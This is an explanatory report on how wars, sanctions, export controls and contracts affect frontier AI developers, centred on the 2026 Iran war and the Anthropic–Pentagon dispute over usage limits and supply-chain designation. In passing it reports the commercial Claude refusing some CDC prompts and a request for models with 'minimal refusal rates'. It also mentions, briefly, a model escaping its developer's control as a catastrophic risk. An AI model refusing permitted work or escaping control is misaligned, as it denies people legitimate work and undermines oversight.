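# Frontier AI Developers' Legal and Commercial Obligations in Geopolitical Conflict

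## Which obligations a conflict can change, and what triggers the change

A frontier developer is a company that trains and offers the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A developer has obligations to governments, customers, suppliers and shareholders, and a war or serious dispute between states can change them. A government may ban a sale that was legal a month earlier, or a missile strike may make it impossible to provide a promised service. Which obligations change, and when, depends on rules that different bodies wrote for different purposes, most of them long before anyone sold access to an AI model.

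### What a developer sells, and the contracts behind it

Most customers buy access to a model that runs on computers the developer owns or rents. They send requests over the internet, and the developer can cut them off. Some developers instead hand over a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone with that file can run the model on their own machines, and the developer has no practical way to take it back. Governments often also want the developer to install the model on closed networks, provide engineers, and adapt the model to particular tasks. The US military, for example, runs Claude on Amazon's cloud for some intelligence functions, according to Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, and the Pentagon's cloud networks share commercial infrastructure with banks and ride-hailing apps.

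AI developers depend on a chain of contracts to run their models. The chain starts with the chip maker. Amazon designs its own AI chips but, as Fortune (2025) reported, has turned to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, among others, to make silicon for its data centres. The next links are the data centre's owner and the cloud provider that rents computing power to the developer, which may be the same firm. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, put Anthropic's deal with Amazon at close to $100 billion and its deal with Google at up to a million chips. Anthropic has spread its computing over Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, though an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* cautioned that contracted capacity may still lack power, permits or a working connection.

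A developer may sell to customers directly, or through a cloud provider or a reseller. A customer who buys cloud services through a reseller may hold two contracts with different terms, one with the reseller and one with the provider, as under the licence terms that AWS (2018), Amazon's cloud business, wrote for such sales. AWS's standard customer agreement has a force majeure clause, which excuses a party from performing when a listed outside event prevents it. The reseller terms in DLT's *Amazon EULA* (undated) remove the supplier's force majeure clauses. If an attack cut off the same service to two customers, one under each set of terms, only the first customer's supplier would have a force majeure clause to rely on.

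Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia supply Anthropic or its suppliers, and Fortune (2026) also listed all four among Anthropic's investors. According to capefearadvisors, Amazon booked a $12.3 billion gain in a single quarter, mostly from its Anthropic stock. A government order that hurts a developer can therefore also hurt the finances of a supplier that owns its stock, even if the order doesn't mention the supplier.

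### Four kinds of obligation

Duties under public law, including export rules, sanctions and government procurement rules, come first because no contract can waive them. Companies often write these duties into their contracts as well. The trade clause of the AWS agreement requires both sides to obey sanctions and export law, and customers must warrant that they are not on any government's list of restricted parties. A customer that turns out to be on such a list has breached the contract, whether or not the state acts.

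Contracts are the second kind of obligation, and their wording determines what a conflict can change. The third kind is duties to investors and insurers. A company that sells shares to the American public must disclose the risks that would matter to a buyer. Anthropic submitted its draft registration statement to the US securities regulator on 1 June 2026, and "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" (Associated Press, November 2026) reported the share sale that followed. Insurers expect the policyholder to disclose relevant facts and keep to the policy's conditions, and war cover often lets the insurer cancel at a few days' notice.

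The fourth kind of obligation is public commitments, which include published principles, safety promises and statements about what a company will never build. On their own, they have little legal force. They gain force when the company writes them into a contract, as it does with a usage policy (the list of things a customer agrees not to do with a model), or when investors rely on them in buying shares.

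In a conflict, public-law duties change when a government acts, and contractual duties change when events meet conditions written in the contract. The duty to inform investors already covers new risks, so it needs no new rule. A public commitment stays the same until the company revises it, so a conflict can leave the company with a promise that is expensive to keep.

### Five things a conflict can do

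A government can forbid a company from doing something or compel it to act. In June 2026, the US government placed an export control on two of Anthropic's models, and the company sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against it (Fortune, 2026). The US government compels companies mainly through rated orders, which are purchase orders under the Defense Production Act that a company must accept and fill ahead of its other work.

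A conflict can excuse a company's failure to meet its obligations, usually through a force majeure clause. It can also lead a government to exclude a supplier. In March 2026, the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the military use of Claude. Companies can come under attack, as Amazon did that same month when Iranian drones or missiles hit three of its data centres in the Gulf, and they can face claims that they helped a customer do wrong.

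Several of these can apply to one company at once. In its court challenge to the designation, Anthropic pointed out that the Department of War had barred other contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Why "war" is not one trigger

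Whether a conflict counts as a war depends on which legal concept of war applies, and there are at least five.

An armed conflict brings into effect the rules of international humanitarian law on whom and what the parties may attack. These rules bind both sides, including a state that had no right to use force. Whether an armed conflict exists depends on the facts and requires no declaration. Between states the threshold is very low. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* cites commentaries by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) under which the capture of one soldier can be enough. The ICRC's test for the end of a conflict, which appears in the State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), is harder to meet. It requires a "general close of military operations" stable enough that a return to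 fighting is no longer a reasonable expectation, and a ceasefire alone may not meet it.

Under US law, a national emergency begins when the President declares one, and no fighting is required. The declaration lets the President use powers in other statutes, above all the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows the President to block property and ban transactions. The emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it. Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) extended an emergency that dates from 2015 and is not tied to any particular war.

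Once the US Treasury puts a person, company or ship on its Specially Designated Nationals List, Americans may not deal with that party without permission. Sanctions can also cover most trade with an entire country, as the American measures against Iran have done. In either case, a company has to check who its customers are and where they are located, whether or not there is an armed conflict.

An export-control finding applies to an item and its destination, user or use. The Commerce Department can require a licence for a chip, software or technical knowledge through a general rule or an "is-informed" letter to one company. Export controls differ from sanctions, though people often confuse them because Commerce also keeps a list of names, the Entity List. That list restricts supplying listed parties with goods and technology covered by the export rules, while the Treasury's sanctions list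 cuts off nearly all dealings with listed parties, including payment.

Finally, the meaning of "war" in a contract or an insurance policy depends on the wording. The AWS clause covers delays and failures that result from "any cause beyond its reasonable control", and lists war as an example alongside embargoes, terrorism and government orders. It does not define war, but the war must have caused the delay or failure, and the clause never excuses a customer from paying what it owes. Another contract might require a declared war, or a war between named powers, so the same facts could lead to a different result.

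### One event, five answers: 28 February 2026

On that day the United States and Israel struck Iran. Iran retaliated within hours, firing missiles and drones at Israel and at US military sites across the Gulf.

The fighting was an armed conflict from the start. Human Rights Watch (2026) classed it as an international armed conflict under the Geneva Conventions, and described the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and other Gulf countries as "effective parties" because they were intercepting Iranian missiles. The law on targeting came to apply in those countries too, which matters to any company with servers there.

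Sources disagree about when the conflict began. The State Department's Legal Adviser, Reed Rubinstein, argued in April that the February strikes were only the latest round of a conflict that had begun by June 2025. Just Security replied that President Trump had announced the "Official END" of the June 2025 war. It also objected that Rubinstein had confused two bodies of law, because the existence of an armed conflict determines which rules apply to the fighting but does not show that the attack was lawful. In a discussion that Brookings published, the war-powers lawyer Tess Bridgeman treated 28 February as the start of the conflict. For a company, the dispute affects only the eight months before February, since no one involved doubts that a conflict existed afterwards.

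Congress neither declared war nor authorised it, so there was no war in the American constitutional sense. In a report to Congress on 2 March, the White House (2026) cited the President's own authority as Commander in Chief as the legal basis for the strikes. A contract that excused performance only in a "declared war" would therefore have remained fully binding, despite thousands of strikes.

US law has another test, "hostilities", which starts a 60-day clock under the War Powers Resolution of 1973. When the 60 days ended on 1 May, the White House (2026) told Congress that the hostilities "have terminated", saying there had been no exchange of fire since a ceasefire on 7 April. Ten days earlier, Rubinstein had written that the armed conflict "continues to this day". Both can be right, because "hostilities" and "armed conflict" are different tests, but the White House's claim is doubtful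 even under the Resolution. Anderson (2026) noted in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* that the Resolution also covers situations where fighting is clearly imminent, that the US Navy had been blockading Iranian ports since 13 April, and that American forces had fired on an Iranian-flagged ship on 19 April.

The emergency powers also predated the attack. Two days after it, the President signed a notice, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (White House, 2026), that extended for one more year a 1995 emergency that would otherwise have lapsed on 15 March. A second Iran emergency, dating from the 1979 hostage crisis, was also in force and renewed separately each year.

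Sanctions changed on a different schedule from the fighting. Broad measures against Iran had existed in various forms since the 1990s, so the strikes themselves added no name to any list. The sharpest change in 2026 was an easing. Under the agreement of 17 June, Washington waived sanctions and let Iran sell its oil freely, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Ten days later, Iran was again attacking US sites in the Gulf in response to American strikes, according to an Iranian state media report cited in Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). A company that treated the easing of sanctions as a sign of peace would have underestimated the danger to its staff and buildings.

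No export-control finding accompanied the attack. The June order on the Claude models was a separate decision, made three and a half months later, and it covered two products.

The AWS clause does not define war, but this hardly matters for data centres in the Gulf, because a missile strike on one is a cause beyond the operator's control on any reading. If a customer's service ran on undamaged machines in Virginia and failed, the clause would not excuse the failure, however large the war, because the war would not have caused it.

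Insurers moved fastest, and the clearest record comes from shipping, where war cover has standard procedures. West P&I's *Notice of Cancellation* (2026) ended some of that insurer's war cover for Iran and the Gulf 72 hours after midnight on 1 March. Its reinsurers had given notice first, and gCaptain (2026) explained that shipowners' mutual insurers must then follow or carry the risk alone. On 3 March the Joint War Committee, a body of London underwriters, added waters around five countries to its high-risk area, as Maritime Professional's *London Marine Insurance Market Widens Risk Zone in Middle East* (2026) reported. One of the five was Djibouti, in East Africa, which Human Rights Watch did not name among the countries struck. Data-centre policies may have different wording and notice periods, but the shipping case shows that underwriters can begin withdrawing private cover within days,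 while lawyers are still arguing about how to classify the fighting.

Courts can also take a war into account without a formal trigger such as a declaration, an emergency or a legal definition. On 8 April, a day after the ceasefire began, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. One reason it gave was its reluctance to manage military purchasing "during an active military conflict", as quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

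### The conflicts used as cases

- Ukraine: Russia took Crimea in 2014 and began its full-scale invasion in February 2022. The related US emergency dates from 6 March 2014, and PRIA's *Ukraine Sanctions Stick Around* (2026) records its latest renewal, by a notice of 18 February 2026.
- Gaza: Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and Israel's war in Gaza followed.
- Iran and the Gulf: the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 21 June 2025, a date that Just Security gives as its entry into the fighting between Israel and Iran. The larger war began on 28 February 2026, with a ceasefire on 7 April and a memorandum in June. On 23 November ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described stalled talks, a continuing blockade and further exchanges of strikes.
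- The United States and China: there is no armed conflict. Washington has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and a separate emergency covers investments in certain Chinese companies, which the President renewed on 5 November 2025 according to the notices in Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2025).
- Taiwan: as of December 2026 there is tension without armed conflict. China claims the island, and TSMC, at the first link of the chain, has its main factories there.

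## Limits that developers set on military use

A developer has usually decided what armed forces may do with its models before any government gives it an order. It can write a limit into the contract, run a filter that blocks certain requests, or train the model to decline them. News reports tend to call all three "guardrails", but a developer may be able to enforce one and not the others.

### Promises, filters and training

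A usage policy is a contractual promise by the customer. If the customer breaks it, the developer can sue or stop supplying the model, but the policy does not prevent the forbidden use, and the developer can act only after learning of the breach. A technical safeguard is software that the developer runs alongside the model, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests. It protects only as long as the developer controls it. Trained behaviour is how the model itself responds to a request, including whether it declines. It remains in place on closed networks that the developer's filters cannot reach, but training is imprecise, and a model usually cannot verify who is asking or why.

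Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of War produced the best account of how these limits work in a military setting. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 2026). The commercial version of Claude has all three kinds of limit. Since March 2025 the Department has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Its filter recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The usage policy for the Department's work always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin called it "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see what the Department did with the model.

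The order contains less detail about how Anthropic trained Claude Gov. Anthropic had tailored it to government work, whereas the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a deployed model, so it could not remove any refusals left in Claude Gov after delivery. To change the model's behaviour, the company has to train a replacement, which the Department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restricted the two uses through safeguards built into its models as well as through its contracts. Such safeguards might make Claude Gov decline a request, but they would not alert Anthropic to it.

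Anthropic could therefore enforce only the contract, and only if someone else told it about a breach. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and that he did not know.

### How companies loosened their bans

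In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting. Employees protested, several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract (Fortune, 2026). The company then published principles that ruled out technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance that broke international norms.

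OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" use until January 2024, when the company deleted those words and kept a narrower rule against using its services to harm people or develop weapons. Military customers could then buy the models for other work, and OpenAI said it was already helping the Pentagon's research agency with cybersecurity tools.

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models under a policy that forbids military and espionage use. In November 2024 it made an exception for US agencies and their contractors, among them Lockheed Martin and Palantir, and in 2025 it extended the exception to more American allies. The ban had kept out only customers willing to obey it, such as American defence contractors. Days before the first exception was announced, news emerged that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an older Llama model despite the ban.

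Google deleted its weapons and surveillance pledges in February 2025. In the announcement, two of its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. No law or order required any of these three changes. At the end of 2024, Fortune (2024) described much of the military's work with generative AI as still small-scale projects and tests, but the market was growing. In July 2025 the Department signed prototype contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Biddle found that all four contracts provided for the company and the military to exchange information, based on records The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act.

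### The "any lawful use" clause

In autumn 2025 the Department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for giving staff access to AI models. It told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the Department and its contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic's policy already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The company gave up most of the remaining limits but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

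On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, made the demand general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) told its procurement chief to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. Hegseth wrote that the Department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", where models do not fully behave as their makers intend.

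An "any lawful use" clause removes the developer's usage policy and lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose. On its own, it does not oblige the developer to switch off a filter or retrain a model that refuses, so the government has to ask for those changes separately. The Department appears to have done so with OpenAI. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described a contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was a draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The document is good evidence of what the Department wanted, but it does not establish that OpenAI agreed.

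The clause's remaining protection depends on the law, which leaves a lot open on both of Anthropic's subjects, surveillance and autonomous weapons. American agencies can buy many kinds of personal data from brokers without a warrant. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* explained that agencies have never had the staff to read everything in a huge database of messages, but a model could do it and give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score, which would currently be lawful. No federal statute bans autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each strike, and the Department can rewrite the directive.

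### From December to the refusal of 26 February

Amodei negotiated mainly with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in early December the two men discussed a hypothetical hypersonic missile attack on the United States that Claude could help to stop, and that Amodei's answer outraged Michael. Michael later stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

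The two men traded emails and draft contract language from that day until 4 March. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, concluded from the emails that the real issue was whether a developer could rule out particular military uses at all, and never access to Claude. Amodei defended the limit on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude could not yet carry it out reliably and that mistakes would be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. In an email of 15 January, he wrote that the proposals came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and did not second-guess the Department's expertise in running operations. He also offered more than once to help the Department move to another supplier.

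Michael told Pirate Wires that both issues were "red herrings". On surveillance, Michael asked why AI companies could buy databases and scrape the internet at mass scale when the Department could not. The obvious difference is that a company cannot arrest anyone, though much of this data is already for sale.

The two sides met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk or might compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act.

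Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*). In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, he accepted that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but objected that today's models were not yet reliable enough. Anthropic could drop that limit once the models improve, but better models would only strengthen its main worry about surveillance. Michael replied on X the same evening, accusing Amodei of a "God-complex" and of wanting to control the US military personally, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

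### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It announced three "red lines" and published some of the contract language, which it amended on 2 March after criticism. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is narrower than the red lines it announced.

| Subject | What OpenAI announced | What the published contract language forbids |
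|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No use to direct them | Directing them independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" |
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | Intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, including through bought personal data (added 2 March) |
| High-stakes automated decisions | No use for them | Taking over decisions for which the same rules require human approval |

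The contract permits "all lawful purposes", and its limit on weapons applies only where some other rule already requires human control. If the Department relaxed its policy and no statute required human control, the limit would weaken too. OpenAI maintains that this cannot happen because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". But in the published language, only the weapons directive has a date, and it appears in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to law and policy without a date. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "human responsibility for the use of force", and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* noted that this closely followed existing Pentagon policy. Anthropic had asked for a ban that did not depend on policy.

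The amended surveillance term is stronger because it covers the purchased data that worried Amodei. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" weaken it, since an analyst looking for foreign agents might collect a great deal of information about Americans without meaning to. The limit on intelligence agencies is harder to assess. OpenAI reports that the Department "affirmed" that agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use its services without a new agreement, but the contract language OpenAI published contains no such term. Fortune (2026) cited an OpenAI executive's assurance that the contract excludes work under Title 50, the part of US law that governs most covert intelligence gathering. OpenAI had not released the full contract when The Intercept (2026) covered the amendment in March.

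OpenAI relies less on these words than on its control of the system. The model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI operates and updates the classifiers, and engineers with security clearances work alongside the military. If that is accurate, OpenAI can see and block a forbidden use, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. It would also mean that the Department, days after denouncing a supplier's "veto", accepted one with more practical power to stop a use. Outsiders cannot check this, because the government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of the contract before releasing it. OpenAI also claims that fully autonomous weapons would need a model installed on the device, which is doubtful. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, and a drone with a data link could meet that definition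 while the model ran in a distant data centre.

Google agreed in April to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", hours after more than 560 employees published a letter urging it to refuse, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, which gave the government a say over technical safeguards as well as freedom from a usage policy. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quoted Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who objected that the company "can't veto usage" and was relying on aspirational language. Google publicly opposes the use of AI for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight", but it is unclear whether the oversight condition applies to both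 uses or only to weaponry.

A company that accepts every lawful use of its general model can still decline to build a particular weapon. In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware.

xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard without a public fight, as Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported on 23 February, and announced no limits of its own comparable to OpenAI's. The xAI and Google contract papers that Biddle obtained contain no oversight section. The government had not yet released either company's contract for classified networks, so the gap is weak evidence about their current terms.

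By late 2026 most of the industry had accepted the clause in some form. In May, according to DW, the Pentagon signed agreements for its classified networks with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and the startup Reflection. In September OpenAI repeated its three red lines and told Biddle that its signed agreement reflected them. Meta was not among the seven companies and still relied on its exception for defence users. Anthropic kept its two limits and remained excluded from new Pentagon work. It had won in the district court in August, but an appeals court ruled for the Pentagon in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

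### Who should decide

The Pentagon's case rests on accountability. Voters elect a President and a Congress, and officials who answer to them decide how the country fights. A company that forbids some lawful military uses of its product takes over part of that decision without being elected. Once the product is embedded in military systems, the company's limit may matter most when there is no time to replace the product. On this view, a supplier of a critical system should accept every lawful use or decline to supply it. The America First Policy Institute backed the government in court. In its statement, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may decline the government's business, but argued that it may not become embedded while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

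The argument that a developer's limits amount to a veto is weak. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, pointed out that the Department knew of Anthropic's restrictions when it signed the contract. Officials who buy a product on stated terms have chosen to accept them, and they can still go to a competitor. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* likewise described the dispute as one over terms the two sides had already agreed. The word "veto" also suggests that Anthropic could stop an operation, but it had no such power over Claude Gov.

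The point about dependence is stronger. Endrias and Rozenshtein conceded that a vendor that can restrict uses during operations creates "a single point of failure", whatever its motives. The Pentagon's best evidence for this is the alleged offer of exceptions by telephone. Commanders can plan around a fixed ban, but if the company might lift a ban on request, the outcome depends on who takes the call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself. Even so, a company that wants to avoid the charge would do better to write its exceptions into the contract, for missile defence for example, than to offer to decide by telephone.

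Anthropic is in the position of an ordinary supplier, which knows how its own product fails. Its testing indicated that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and a mistake could kill civilians or the customer's own soldiers. Suppliers are generally free to refuse to sell a product for a use that would be unsafe, unless a law compels them. The customer loses little, because other companies sell similar models.

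Critics can object to the safety argument on two grounds. First, the Pentagon tests each model itself and knows far more than Anthropic about the conditions in which it would use one, so it is not obvious that the supplier's judgement of an acceptable error rate should prevail. Second, safety does not fully explain the surveillance limit. Anthropic's concern that Claude might collect too much is about performance, but its main complaint is that the law has fallen behind the technology, which is the kind of political judgement the Pentagon reserves for elected officials. A supplier may still refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it then has to defend the refusal on grounds of conscience rather than engineering knowledge.

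The claim that the customer can buy elsewhere depends on timing. Until xAI's agreement in February, Claude was the only model available on the military's most sensitive systems, so replacing it would have meant delay. By May the Department had deals with seven other companies. The argument would also fail if every leading developer insisted on the same two limits, because the industry would then in effect be setting military policy. Several developers publicly claim similar limits, but the contracts they accepted leave the Department much freer than Anthropic's would have.

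On balance, the supplier has the better argument when a limit is fixed and the customer knows about it before buying, as it did here. The Pentagon's argument becomes stronger when the limit is vague, or when the supplier can change it after the military has come to depend on the product.

Both arguments are based on existing law, which Congress could change. Axios reported in April that legislators were far from passing limits on military AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, arguing that an operator with less than five seconds merely rubber-stamps the machine's choice. A statute of this kind would answer the complaint that unelected executives set the rules, and it would bind every supplier. It might also guard against misuse by the government. PTI's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026)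 reported the argument that keeping a person in the "kill chain", the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike, protects democracy. Anthropic's terms would have kept a person there only while the Pentagon used Claude.

### How far a public commitment binds

Suppose a publicly traded developer has promised on its website never to build weapons. A war begins, the company deletes the promise, and a week later it signs a contract for targeting software. Several areas of American law, none of them written for this case, might apply.

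Contract law helps only someone to whom the company made an enforceable promise. A customer could have insisted on a clause barring the developer from weapons work, but few have the bargaining power, and the two parties could later agree to remove it. A usage policy doesn't help, because it contains the customer's promises to the developer, which the developer can waive. The people whom the weapons might harm are not parties to these agreements. American courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract, when someone reasonably relied on it to their detriment and injustice would otherwise follow. An engineer who turned down a better-paid job because of the pledge might try this argument, and The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that Anthropic's stance could help it recruit idealistic engineers. The engineer would have to show that the website contained a definite promise about the future,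 and even if they won, the court would probably award money and leave the weapons contract in place.

Under consumer-protection law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. In California, private parties can also sue if they lost money or property because of the deception. Statements about corporate ethics are not automatically exempt. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's highest court let a lawsuit proceed over Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. But a developer that honestly held a policy against weapons work, dropped it and announced the change has deceived nobody. It would face greater legal risk if it had signed a weapons contract while the policy was still online and attracting subscribers.

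Investors face a similar obstacle. They must generally show that a statement was false or misleading and that a reasonable investor would have thought it important. The usual fraud claim also requires intent or recklessness, and a loss when the truth came out. Courts often treat statements of corporate values as aspirations, not guarantees. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Hewlett-Packard on that ground, although its chief executive had broken the ethics code that the company promoted. A wartime defence contract might also raise the share price, leaving no loss to claim. The rules are stricter for a company that has just gone public. Buyers can sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement without proving intent, but the statement must have been false when the registration took effect, so a later change of policy is not enough.

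Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. The statute lets only shareholders sue to enforce this duty, not the other people affected. Those shareholders must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Directors satisfy the duty if they are properly informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that a person of sound judgement could approve. A board that judged weapons work necessary to defend a democracy at war would probably meet this test. The duty is more useful to a board that wants to keep a pledge to limit military use, because directors can cite it when shareholders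 complain about a lost contract.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to making a safety promise binding. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and must follow it. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including materially false statements about compliance. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law covers dangers such as help with biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so it would not cover ordinary targeting software for the US military. If a company chose to include a pledge against weapons work in its framework and later dropped it, the Attorney General might have a case over any weapons work the company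 did before publishing the change, but not over the decision to drop the pledge.

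## Exclusion from government supply chains

When a supplier refuses the government's terms, the government can buy from someone else. After Anthropic rejected the "any lawful use" clause on 26 February 2026, the Department of War went further and designated the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. The designation excluded Claude from other companies' military contracts as well as Anthropic's own. The Department made the designation twice, under two statutes. By October, the courts had overturned one designation but not the other.

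### What a designation adds to a refusal to buy

An agency can let a contract expire without making any finding about the supplier, which can bid for the next one. The agency can also end most contracts early for its own convenience. Either decision affects only that contract, so other contractors may still build the supplier's product into what they sell to the agency.

Debarment excludes a company from contracts across the federal government, usually for no more than three years. An official can impose it for fraud, repeated failure to perform or some other sign that the company is not a responsible supplier. The company receives the reasons and can contest them. A rule quoted in Judge Rita Lin's summary judgment order bars other contractors from giving a debarred company a subcontract above $45,000 without a compelling reason, unless the subcontract is for an off-the-shelf product. Debarment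 responds mainly to a company's past conduct, whereas a supply chain designation rests on a prediction about what somebody might do to a product.

Unlike a company on the Treasury's sanctions list, a designated supplier keeps its commercial customers. Secretary Hegseth blurred this difference when he at first tried to stop military contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all. Just Security argued that pressing third parties to drop Anthropic, on top of a government-wide ban, went beyond operational judgement and amounted to a legal sanction.

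### The two statutes

Congress passed the older law, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it was concerned that global supply chains exposed the military to counterfeit parts and malicious code. Pentagon instructions from 2012 described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, described § 4713 as rarely used.

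| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | The Secretary of War | The head of a federal agency |
| Definition of the risk | "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | "any person may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" an information-technology product |
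| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance, though the Constitution may | Notice and a chance to respond before the decision or, in urgent cases, as soon as practicable afterwards |
| Reach over contractors | Products and services for national security systems, including those from subcontractors | The agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work |
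| Reviewing court | A federal district court, then the regional appeals court | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, on a petition filed within 60 days |

Both laws require the official to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Under § 3252, the Secretary must also tell congressional committees which lesser measures he considered. Neither law gives the official control over a contractor's business outside government work.

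### From the President's post to the removal order

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the Department of War's 5 p.m. deadline, President Trump told every federal agency in a Truth Social post to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Department and similar users six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

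A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Department to designate Anthropic, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred a company selling boots to the Army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

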